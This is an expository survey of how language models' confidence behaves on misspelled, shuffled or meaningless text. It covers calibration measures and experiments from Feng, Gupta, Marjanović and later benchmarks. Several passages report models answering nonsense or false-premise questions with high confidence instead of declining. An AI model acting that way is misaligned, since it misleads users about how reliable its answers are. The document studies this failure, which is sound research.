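# Overconfidence of language models on heavily corrupted text, and whether calibration corrects it

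## What confidence means, and what it should be on damaged text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, including the possible answers to a question. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it gives. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, for example, when it gives a batch of answers 95% confidence and 75% of them are right.

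Misspellings, scrambled letters and missing words make a question harder to answer, so a language model's accuracy drops. Its confidence should drop too, but often stays high. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, cut questions down to one or two words and got the same answers at nearly the same confidence. Later researchers have tried to fix this, mostly with calibration, which adjusts confidence to match accuracy. How bad the problem is, and whether a fix has worked, depends on which quantity we measure as confidence and what its value should be when the text is partly or wholly unreadable.

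### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is a model that chooses among fixed options. It first produces one raw score, a logit, for each option. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_N))

Suppose a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and its logits are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes the largest probability as the confidence, here 0.936.

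Two properties of the softmax matter for damaged text. First, it depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 104, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. Second, the largest of N probabilities that sum to one is at least 1/N, so a classifier with two labels has at least 50% confidence in its answer, even on gibberish.

Generative models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a softmax to give every token in the vocabulary a probability at each step. On multiple-choice questions, one can read off the probability of the answer letter. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales these probabilities so that the answer letters alone sum to one. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines confidence both with and without the rescaling. If "A" has probability 0.54, the other letters share 0.06, and the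 remaining 0.40 sits on other tokens, then confidence in "A" is 0.54 unscaled and 0.90 rescaled. On badly damaged text, the discarded 0.40 might well include the openings of replies like "I can't read this", so rescaling could hide evidence that the text is unreadable to the model. Neither number suits a model that reasons at length before answering, because both describe the first token rather than the eventual answer.

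*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) scores answers of several tokens by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. For example, three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 multiply to 0.432, and the cube root of that is 0.76. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it, across 20 pairings of a model with a question set. After the bare question, the mean score was 0.149, and confidence was below accuracy in 18 pairings. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the mean was 0.732, and confidence was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers can therefore look underconfident or overconfident depending on the text before them. An experiment on damaged text changes that text on purpose, so it has to keep the rest of the prompt fixed to attribute a shift in confidence to the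 damage.

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers when asked, and this stated confidence behaves differently from a probability read off the softmax. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that stated values are often multiples of 5% and tend to be lower than the token probabilities. Stated values also don't have to sum to 1. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) added up the confidences that a Qwen reasoning model stated for its different answers to the same question, and the totals differed from 1 by about 5 on average. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that overconfidence shrinks when the prompt presents the model's answer as something the user wrote. Because of these differences, it helps to use "confidence" only for output probabilities and "stated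 confidence" for what the model writes out.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. In the example Guo and colleagues give, out of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, 80 should be right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

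ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy of bin − mean confidence of bin|

For example, a model might give 80 answers with confidence 0.95 and get 60 right, so accuracy in that bin is 0.75 and the gap is 0.20. It might give another 20 answers with confidence 0.65 and get 10 right, for a gap of 0.15. The ECE over all 100 answers is then 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.19. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, which treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so a high ECE on noisy text is not by itself evidence of overconfidence. One can keep the sign instead, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* when they compared a model's confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

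Users often need confidence to help them pick out the answers worth checking. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well it does this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties count as half a win, so a useless score gets 0.5. The 100 answers above contain 70 right and 30 wrong, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 600 of them, the lower in 200, and the same in 1,300. Counting half the ties as wins, AUROC is (600 + 650) / 2,100, or about 0.60, which is slightly better than chance.

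If every one of those 100 answers instead gets a confidence of 0.70, the ECE is zero, because accuracy is also 70%. But all 2,100 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. The confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to pick out the answers to distrust. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, confirmed it in a simulation with 100,000 questions, where one constant value scored 0.00 on ECE and 0.50 on AUROC. Nearly constant confidence also occurs in products. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a language model that runs on users' own devices had a mean stated confidence of 98.8% on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.471.

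Matta and colleagues point out that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on the whole set but badly miscalibrated on part of it. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of French text with light and heavy alterations, gives an example. When Qwen3-14B gave answers a confidence of about 46%, 50.91% of them were right on the original text and 33.58% on the heavily altered text. Heavy alteration thus turned mild underconfidence into overconfidence at this confidence level, but ECE over the full range of confidence can change very little when this happens.

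The best-known correction for miscalibration, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax. Researchers fit T on questions with known answers, and a T above 1 lowers confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted a T of 4.1 to OpenAI's GPT-4o on four-option factual questions and obtained an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046.

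### Two kinds of damage

What confidence *should* do on damaged text depends on whether a right answer survives the damage. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, use a line from a film review, which a model has to label positive or negative:

- Original: "an artful intelligent film that stays within the confines of a well-established genre"
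- With a typing error: "an artful intelligegt film that stays within the confines of a well-established genre"
- With the content words gone: "an that within the of a"

The typing error is label-preserving noise. The review is still positive, so a model that answers "negative" is wrong. Deleting the content words is a destructive transformation because the six words left are neither positive nor negative.

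Noise that leaves the correct answer unchanged still lowers accuracy, even in fairly recent models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) put single-character typos into 5% of the words in a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.01% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and from 91.26% to 86.45% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The OpenAI model's accuracy fell although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo. Confidence should fall by as much as accuracy does.

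Xia and colleagues want a confidence score to stay constant when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning and the model's answer don't. This would cover a typo that changes neither, but it still allows confidence to fall on questions where damage has changed the answer. There is some reason to think a model could limit the drop to those questions. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the answers that flipped most often under noise were those with the smallest lead over their rivals before the noise was added.

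The standard for destructive transformations comes from *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021), which defines them as changes after which none of the available labels applies. The paper argues that a reliable model would then pick one of the N labels at random with confidence near 1/N, which is 50% for two labels and 33% for three. Crowd workers checked whether the paper's nine transformations destroyed meaning. They judged between 80% and 100% of the transformed sentences incomprehensible, depending on the transformation, compared with 8% of untouched sentences.

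Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, apply the same standard to generative models. They replace the question's text with "N/A" and adjust the model until it gives every answer the same probability.

I think 1/N is a good yardstick, though a rough one.

If 70% of the reviews in a collection are positive, a model with no other evidence could reasonably put 70% on "positive". An input meant to be empty may also carry information by accident. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model leans towards yes, perhaps because the two texts match. Gupta and colleagues sort a review's words alphabetically as one of their transformations. This makes the review incomprehensible but leaves words like "artful" and "intelligent" intact, so a person forced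 to guess would do better than chance. None of this would justify 95% confidence in a label for "an that within the of a". Open-ended questions have no fixed number of answers N, so the most one can ask is that confidence be low.

Expected calibration error (ECE) has no meaning on destroyed text, because it compares confidence with accuracy and no answer is right. If every answer counts as wrong, accuracy is zero and ECE equals mean confidence. If the original label still counts as right, a model that confidently repeats its old answer when given word salad gets a good score despite being overconfident. Gupta and colleagues avoid both problems by reporting mean confidence alongside agreement, the share of predictions that stay the same after the damage.

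The same kind of damage can leave some problems solvable and others not. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model (one that fills in an answer over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right), on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 0.765 when words were swapped for common human misspellings, which leave the numerals unchanged, and 0.37 when characters were transposed. Some of the transposed problems had presumably lost the information needed to solve them, so an average over the whole set mixes questions where confidence should fall a little with questions where it should fall to a very low level.

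### Three claims about confidence and noise

Writers make three claims, sometimes in the same paragraph: that confidence rises as text gets worse, that it stays high, and that it falls more slowly than accuracy. The invented numbers below show what each would look like under label-preserving noise, for a model that starts out nearly calibrated.

| | No words damaged | 25% damaged | 50% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
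| Accuracy | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Confidence, if it rises | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| Confidence, if it stays high | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Confidence, if it falls more slowly than accuracy | 91% | 84% | 74% |

All three end in overconfidence, by 42, 36 and 19 percentage points, but they imply quite different things about the model. If confidence rose with damage, it would be misleading as a warning, because the least readable text would look the safest. If confidence falls too slowly, it still moves in the right direction but needs a larger correction. Saying that it falls too slowly requires an accuracy to compare it with, so the claim can't apply to destroyed text, where the comparison is with 1/N.

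The literature blurs the distinction between confidence that rises, stays high, or falls more slowly than accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues write that model confidence increases on highly perturbed data, citing Feng and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues. Feng and colleagues show individual questions where confidence rose as words were removed, but average confidence fell slightly on two of their three tasks and rose on the other. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, mean confidence was a little lower on meaningless text than on intact text in all five datasets. Most of these results are better described as confidence staying high than as confidence increasing. In their own experiments, Marjanović and colleagues found that uncertainty, measured by how evenly the probabilities spread over the labels, often grew with noise, but not as fast as accuracy declined.

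Stated confidence can also fall more slowly than accuracy on undamaged text. Wang and colleagues tested a model with training meant to improve its stated confidence on two sets of undamaged mathematics problems, one much harder than the other. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, while mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. To tell whether text damage causes a similar lag, one would need to know how the same model does on clean questions that are equally hard.

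## Confidence on text whose meaning has been removed

Marjanović and colleagues, surveying earlier work, write that on highly perturbed data "model confidence increases, even with the addition of calibration methods". They cite this as a reason to measure uncertainty in ways besides output probabilities.

The two cited papers, by Feng and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, both contain cases where confidence rose on meaningless text, but the results depend heavily on how each experiment damaged the text. Only Gupta and colleagues tried calibration methods, and they scored the methods by agreement, not confidence.

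### Cutting a question down word by word

Feng and colleagues were studying methods that explain a model's answer by highlighting the words that mattered most to it. One such method deletes a word and records how far confidence drops. If x is the input, y the model's answer and f(y | x) the probability the model gives that answer, the importance of the i-th word is

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

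where x₋ᵢ is the input without that word. If deleting a word takes confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, its importance is 0.30. If confidence rises to 0.92 instead, its importance is −0.02. The exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every word, so Feng and colleagues approximated it from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. The approximation picked the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

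Highlighting keeps the words with high importance. Feng and colleagues threw away the words with low importance, in a procedure they call input reduction:

1. Compute the importance of every word that remains.
2. Delete the least important one.
3. If the model still gives the same answer, go back to step 1. If the answer changes, restore the word and stop.

Deleting only the least important word each time can stop too early, when another order of deletions would have removed more words. The method therefore uses beam search, which tries deleting each of several of the least important words at each step (up to five here) and follows the different orders in parallel to find the shortest input that keeps the answer.

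The experiments covered three tasks, and in each the procedure shortened one piece of text and left the rest of the input unchanged. The models were recurrent networks, which read text word by word. Transformers have since largely replaced them.

| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | Decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise | Answer a question about an image |
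| Model | DrQA | BiMPM | Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer |
| Shortened text | Question | Hypothesis | Question |
| Mean words left | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Average confidence | Slightly down | Slightly down | Up |

The best-known example is a question about the inventor Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" According to the paragraph that accompanies the question, the money paid for experiments in Colorado Springs, and DrQA gave that answer with confidence 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", DrQA gave the same answer with confidence 0.91.

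In other examples, confidence fell. Confidence in "contradiction" dropped from 0.977 to 0.706 when the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing". For a question about the colour of a flower, cut to "flower?", the paper reports a fall from 0.827 to 0.819 in one place and a rise from 0.847 to 0.918 in another. Feng and colleagues plot the distribution of confidence before and after reduction but give no means, so one can't say how large the average rise on VQA was.

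To check that the reduced inputs were meaningless, the researchers took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and showed crowd workers either the original or the reduced version. On SQuAD, the workers' score for overlap with the right answer fell from 80.6 to 31.7. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When other workers chose between the reduced text and text of the same length with words deleted at random, they split almost evenly.

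The SNLI result is less clear-cut. People's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% on entailment examples, from 76.2% to 60.6% on contradiction examples, and only from 55.4% to 52.7% on neutral ones. The three accuracies on reduced text average 47%, whereas someone guessing without reading would average 33% however they guessed. The participants must have learned something from the one or two words left in the hypothesis, so a reliable model's confidence could reasonably have stayed somewhat above a third.

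### What the search does to the numbers

Input reduction is a poor guide to what happens when words go missing by accident, because it looks for the deletions that lower confidence least and rejects any that change the answer. If deleting a word typically moves a model's confidence up or down by a point or two, then the best of the eleven possible first deletions from an eleven-word question will very often raise it. The search then repeats this on the remaining ten words. Some rise in confidence along the way is therefore expected, even from a model whose confidence falls when words are deleted at random.

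One full path from the paper shows both the selection effect and a real fault in the model. In the paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. DrQA outputs one probability for where the answer starts and another for where it ends.

| Question | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
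| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The second row shows the fault. Without "Broncos", the question fits two teams and two training grounds, so a careful reader would put about 50% on Stanford, but DrQA's confidence barely changed. The search doesn't explain this, since it chose "Broncos" because the model's confidence didn't depend on the word that decides the answer.

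But the last row shows that confidence can fall steeply when text is damaged. Deleting "Where" lowered the start probability from 0.93 to 0.40, although the answer was still Stanford. Before that deletion, confidence had risen slightly between the first row and the sixth. A procedure that chooses the deletions that lower confidence least, for as long as it can, will mostly show the small rise.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, two transformers trained on large amounts of general text before learning the task. They expected such models to be less confident on odd inputs. On SQuAD, they could still cut questions from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3 without changing BERT's answer, and BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of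 cases. In 40% of cases, BERT gave the same answer with no question at all.

That 85% is the best evidence in this early work that confidence rises, but it comes from the same kind of search. As a control, Longpre and colleagues deleted words at random until each question was as short as its fragment. BERT's answers scored 87.7 for overlap with the right answer on the full questions and 26.4 on the random fragments, so losing nine words usually changes the answer. The random fragments are the fairer test of damage, but Longpre and colleagues report only BERT's performance on them, not its confidence.

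Evidence also suggests that the fragments aren't peculiar to one model. BERT models trained from different random starting points produced fragments with 57% overlap, compared with 14% for random fragments. Feng and colleagues fed 150 of their SNLI fragments to a model with a different design, and it gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the fragments carry useful signals that people can't read. If they are right, some of the confidence is justified. But that wouldn't explain why models are so often more confident on a fragment than on the question it came from, which contains the same signals and more.

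### Nine kinds of word salad

Gupta and colleagues corrupted text using fixed rules and kept it whether or not the model's answer changed, which removes most of the selection effect. They trained a separate copy of RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, on each of five datasets. The task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise in MNLI and SNLI, whether two texts are paraphrases in QQP and MRPC, and whether a film review is positive or negative in SST-2.

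Four of their nine transformations rearrange or copy whole texts. Another four use the same gradient-based importance scores as input reduction, so they still involve a little selection. The ninth, PBSMT, uses an old-fashioned statistical translation system. For MNLI, for instance, they trained one only on pairs labelled "entailment", so its output contains phrases typical of an entailed hypothesis but makes no sense. The table gives the MNLI results. Random guessing would produce 33% in each of the last two columns.

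| Transformation | What it does | Judged incomprehensible | Agreement | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Puts the words in alphabetical order | 94% | 79.1% | 94.9% |
| Reverse | Reverses the word order | 96% | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Shuffle | Shuffles until no two neighbours remain together | 94% | 79.4% | 94.9% |
| CopySort | Swaps one text for the sorted words of the other | 95% | 90.5% | 98.0% |
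| Drop | Deletes the least important half of the words | 86% | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Repeat | Overwrites that half with an important word | 100% | 49.7% | 90.5% |
| Replace | Overwrites that half with random words | 91% | 63.0% | 94.8% |
| CopyOne | Swaps one text for the most important word of the other | 100% | 80.4% | 94.9% |
| PBSMT | Writes a new text with the translation system | 80% | 57.0% | 95.1% |

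The third column comes from crowd workers, who judged 100 sentences per transformation, with each case decided by a majority of three. For the two copying transformations, Gupta and colleagues measure agreement by how often the model answers "entailment" (or "paraphrase" on the paraphrase datasets), which is the answer they expect from a model that relies on shared words. They don't measure how often the model keeps its original answer, because none of the original second text is left.

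Repeat changed about half of RoBERTa's answers and Shuffle changed about a fifth, yet mean confidence was above 90% for both. If the model switched answers because the text had become unreadable to it, its confidence in the new answers should have been much lower.

Averaged over all the transformations, confidence before and after looks like this:

| Dataset | Intact text | Meaningless text | 1/N | Fall, as a share of the fall to 1/N |
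|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 98.27% | 94.63% | 33.33% | 5.6% |
| SNLI | 98.38% | 92.46% | 33.33% | 9.1% |
| QQP | 98.89% | 98.78% | 50% | 0.2% |
| MRPC | 98.40% | 97.77% | 50% | 1.3% |
| SST-2 | 99.75% | 99.13% | 50% | 1.2% |

On every dataset, confidence fell by less than a tenth of the distance it should have fallen, so "stays high" is accurate.

Two things complicate that reading a little. RoBERTa's confidence was already close to 100% on intact text, so it had almost no room to rise (at most a quarter of a percentage point on SST-2). Also, when confidence is near 100%, even a small fall can multiply the probability given to the other labels. That probability roughly tripled on MNLI (from 1.73% to 5.37%) and more than tripled on SST-2 (from 0.25% to 0.87%). RoBERTa's outputs did change in response to the corruption, but its confidence fell far too little.

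Confidence rose on some individual examples after corruption. One pair of questions concerns how to find out which operating system is on a computer. After Repeat changed the second question to "out out i find out what out out i find?", RoBERTa's confidence that the two were paraphrases went from 99.53% to 99.98%.

In the appendix breakdown by Gupta and colleagues, mean confidence was higher on transformed text than on intact text in six of the 42 combinations of dataset and transformation tested. Four of the six were on QQP, where every importance-based transformation raised mean confidence, to between 99.20% and 99.86%. The other two were the copying transformations on MRPC.

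Some of this confidence might be defensible, since word salad isn't a paraphrase of anything and perhaps a model should be very sure that the answer is "no". That doesn't justify the copying results. With CopyOne on MRPC, the second text is a single word taken from the first, and RoBERTa called the two texts paraphrases in 100% of cases, with mean confidence 99.76%. For inference, one might similarly defend calling a meaningless hypothesis "neutral". Gupta and colleagues reject this because a shuffled hypothesis isn't a sentence at all, so it can't be a sentence unrelated to the premise. The defense also doesn't fit RoBERTa's answers, which were "entailment" 90.5% of the time when the hypothesis was just the premise's words in alphabetical order.

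The appendix also compares two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa on MNLI. The lowest mean confidence for any model on any transformation was 79%, for the larger BERT on Repeat.

### Whether shuffled text still carries the answer

Sorting, reversing and shuffling change the order of the words but remove none of them, and the words alone can reveal a lot. If a model can still work out the answer from a shuffled sentence, its confidence may be justified even if crowd workers, judging from their own reading, call the sentence incomprehensible.

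Gupta and colleagues tested whether people could label the transformed text. They asked crowd workers to reconstruct 450 transformed MNLI pairs, 50 for each transformation, as best they could and then choose a label. The workers recovered the original label in 35% of cases, compared with 77% on intact pairs. On film reviews they recovered it in 49%, compared with 83%. Chance is 33% for the inference task and 50% for the reviews, so the workers did about as well as guessing.

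These figures pool all nine transformations, however. People may have done reasonably well on shuffled sentences and badly on the rest.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested shuffling alone, moving every word of both premise and hypothesis out of its original position. They asked two experts in the task to label 200 of the resulting pairs. One expert was right 58% of the time and the other 38%, so a careful reader can sometimes do well above chance. Both did much worse than the larger version of RoBERTa, but the comparison is unfair to them because Sinha and colleagues had picked only shuffles that the model labelled correctly.

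Sinha and colleagues also report that transformers were very confident on shuffled text. They measured this with entropy, which is low when one of the three labels has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly. BART, another transformer, had the lowest entropy, and older recurrent and convolutional networks were less confident. This result also involves some selection, because they computed entropy only on shuffles where the model got the right label, which leaves out those where low confidence was most likely.

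Recent models can still use text whose words have been shuffled. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) corrupted the written reasoning for competition mathematics problems and had language models extract the answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words were in random order, and below 3% when each word was replaced by a random one. This task is easier than judging how two sentences relate, since the answer may appear in the text as a number, and the results cover only accuracy. Still, they are evidence against the claim that shuffling always destroys meaning for a model.

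I therefore accept part of the objection. On shuffled inference pairs, the right level of confidence is probably above a third, perhaps near an expert's 58%, but it is far below RoBERTa's 95%. The most generous assumptions are that shuffling left every answer intact and that all of RoBERTa's original answers were right. Even then, it would have been right on 79.4% of the shuffled MNLI pairs with 94.9% confidence, which is overconfident by more than 15 percentage points. The objection has little force for CopyOne, where a single word replaces the whole text.

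### Generative models and missing meaning

RoBERTa had to choose a label, whereas generative models can reply that the text makes no sense. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly count how often generative models do this, so they measure refusals and wording more than confidence.

The nearest modern counterpart to deleting "Broncos" is an experiment in *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, 2026). Sadi wrote 142 factual questions in two forms, a complete one and one that leaves out who or what the question is about. Models asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, counting the answer to the complete question as correct. Almost half the answers were still right, which suggests that many of the incomplete questions had an obvious reading.

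Sadi measured confidence through hedges, with two raters noting whether the model volunteered any expression of doubt in each answer. Sadi didn't measure output probabilities or ask for stated confidence. Wrong answers contained a hedge in 27.3% of cases on incomplete questions and 22.3% on complete ones, a difference too small to count as evidence of more hedging. Using hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56. As in the older results, removing the deciding words made little difference to how sure the answers sounded, but the model could have assigned almost any probability to an answer it gave without a hedge.

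Other tests use fluent but meaningless questions. BullshitBench, published by the AI model comparison site Arena, has 100 of these, built from real terms in fields like medicine and finance. Three language models grade whether each reply rejects the question, partly rejects it, or answers as though it were valid. Clear rejections ranged from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also one of the graders. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 clearly rejected 48%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve results, and it worsened them in several model families.

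*AbstentionBench*, a 2025 comparison of 20 models, similarly found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises.

In the older work, RoBERTa and its relatives all responded to word salad in much the same way, which made the problem look like a property of language models in general. The range of results on BullshitBench, from 2% to 91%, suggests that training has a lot to do with it. But the BullshitBench questions are grammatical and properly spelled, and a model that detects fluent nonsense might do better or worse on a sentence whose words have been sorted alphabetically. Neither BullshitBench nor the word-salad test recorded the models' confidence.

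*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) removes the question altogether and leaves only the answer options, which in some versions include "I don't know". This is close to the empty questions of Longpre and colleagues. The paper compares accuracy with and without reasoning. It also tests whether OpenAI's GPT-5 can tell from a model's written reasoning whether the model's answer is right, and finds no obvious cues that would let it. A user reading the reasoning would presumably have the same difficulty.

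Models also find nonexistent patterns in numbers. In *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), models had to explain number series, some of them random, and they often asserted a pattern. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini proposed links to atomic numbers, tarot and telephone country codes that didn't fit the series.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* audits Apple's on-device language model and does report stated confidence. Given questions built on false premises, the model failed to decline and answered with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Its stated confidence also averaged almost 99 on ordinary factual questions, so this result is weak evidence of anything specific to false premises. Apple's software doesn't reveal the model's output probabilities, so the audit couldn't check whether they were any lower.

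These tests therefore leave open whether a current generative model's probabilities behave like RoBERTa's when the text is meaningless. This would be simple to test with an open model. One could apply Gupta and colleagues' transformations to multiple-choice questions, then record the probability of each answer letter and the total probability of everything else. If the model has learned to point out nonsense, that total might rise while the letter probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, stay as concentrated on one answer as they were for the original questions.

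## How confidence changes as noise increases, by model and type of noise

The word-salad experiments compare confidence only before and after a text has lost its meaning. Adding noise in steps shows whether confidence rises, holds or falls more slowly than accuracy as the text gets worse. Marjanović and colleagues did this with five small language models. Confidence usually fell, but with some kinds of noise it fell much too little, and on one task it rose.

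### Seven kinds of noise, in steps

Marjanović and colleagues trained each model on clean examples of a task and then damaged only the test texts. Three of the models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, process each word using the words on both sides of it. The other two, GPT-2 and OPT, process text from left to right, as most current generative models do, but have only about 350 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), very few by today's standards.

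Two of the tasks were to label film reviews and tweets as positive or negative, and the third was to detect hate speech in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. On clean text, the models' accuracy was at least 91% on the film reviews and tweets and between 66% and 70% on HateXplain. The film-review test set has only 62 reviews, so one review shifts accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

| Noise | What happens to a word | Example |
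|---|---|---|
| Masking | The model's token for a hidden word replaces it | |
| Unknown word | The model's token for a word it doesn't know replaces it | |
| Character insertion | It gains a random character | "intDelligent" |
| Character swap | A random character replaces one of its own | "Pell" for "well" |
| Keyboard slip | A character from a nearby key replaces one of its own | "intelligegt" |
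| l33t | Similar-looking digits and symbols replace its letters | "ln7311193n7" |
| Synonym | A related word replaces it | "sound" for "intelligent" |

Synonyms don't always preserve the label. In the paper's own example, "disingenous" (sic) replaces "artful", which turns praise into criticism.

The noise levels were 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the words. A text stayed intact until the percentage came to at least one whole word, so a 12-word review has no damage at the 5% level. The researchers chose which words to damage in three ways:

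- at random
- starting with the words that human annotators had marked as important, then going through the rest by part of speech
- starting with the words to which the model's output was most sensitive, according to its gradient

They didn't record confidence directly. One of their two measures was the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N)

With two labels, higher entropy always means lower confidence. Probabilities of 95% and 5% have an entropy of 0.20, 70% and 30% have 0.61, and an even split has the maximum, 0.69. With the three labels of HateXplain, higher entropy usually means lower confidence.

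The other measure uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. Engineers normally use it only during training, but leaving it on during testing makes the network slightly different on every run. One can then run the same text many times, average the probabilities and take the entropy of the average. This is meant to pick up disagreement between runs, which a single run would hide. Suppose half the runs give "positive" a probability of 95% and the other half give it 15%. The average is 55%, with an entropy of 0.69, although the individual runs have entropies of only 0.20 and 0.42.

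### What happened to the five models

Accuracy fell with nearly every kind of noise, and confidence usually fell too. Marjanović and colleagues note that this contrasts with the earlier studies they had cited as evidence that confidence rises with noise.

They also write that uncertainty didn't rise as fast as accuracy fell. This is hard to judge from their measurements, because entropy and accuracy have different units and they don't compute calibration error. According to the appendix, uncertainty rose at about the rate that accuracy fell for most kinds of noise, except masking, unknown-word tokens and l33t.

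In two cases, uncertainty lagged behind the loss of accuracy regardless of the units used. When l33t spelling replaced words in film reviews, BERT's accuracy dropped steeply while both measures of uncertainty rose little or not at all. RoBERTa's uncertainty on film reviews rose only slightly across noise types, although its accuracy fell as much as that of the other models. This fits the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose RoBERTa models had over 90% confidence on most word salad. GPT-2 was much more uncertain than the other models, which may mean that it was better calibrated on noisy text or just that it was underconfident on clean text.

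Masking had the largest overall effect on both accuracy and uncertainty, while keyboard slips and synonyms had the smallest. The synonym result is hard to interpret. The paper says about 16% of the words in the film reviews could be replaced with synonyms, which would explain a small effect. But it describes those words as mostly slang, misspellings and unusual hashtags, which sound more like the words that have no synonym.

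On HateXplain, models became more confident when the text was corrupted with unknown-word tokens or l33t, even though accuracy fell sharply under l33t. The appendix also includes masking among the types of noise that raised confidence, and lists the affected models as BERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and OPT. The HateXplain results are this experiment's strongest evidence that noise raises confidence.

Marjanović and colleagues suspect that the training posts are responsible. Some people disguise offensive words with digits, so a model could learn to treat such spellings as a sign of abuse. Their checks give this little support. Words that mix letters and digits were slightly more common in neutral posts (0.975% of words) than in the other two classes (0.695% and 0.912%), though in neutral posts they tended to be terms like "WW2". Methods for highlighting influential words didn't single out the l33t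 spellings either. This explanation also wouldn't cover masking, because people don't type mask tokens in their posts.

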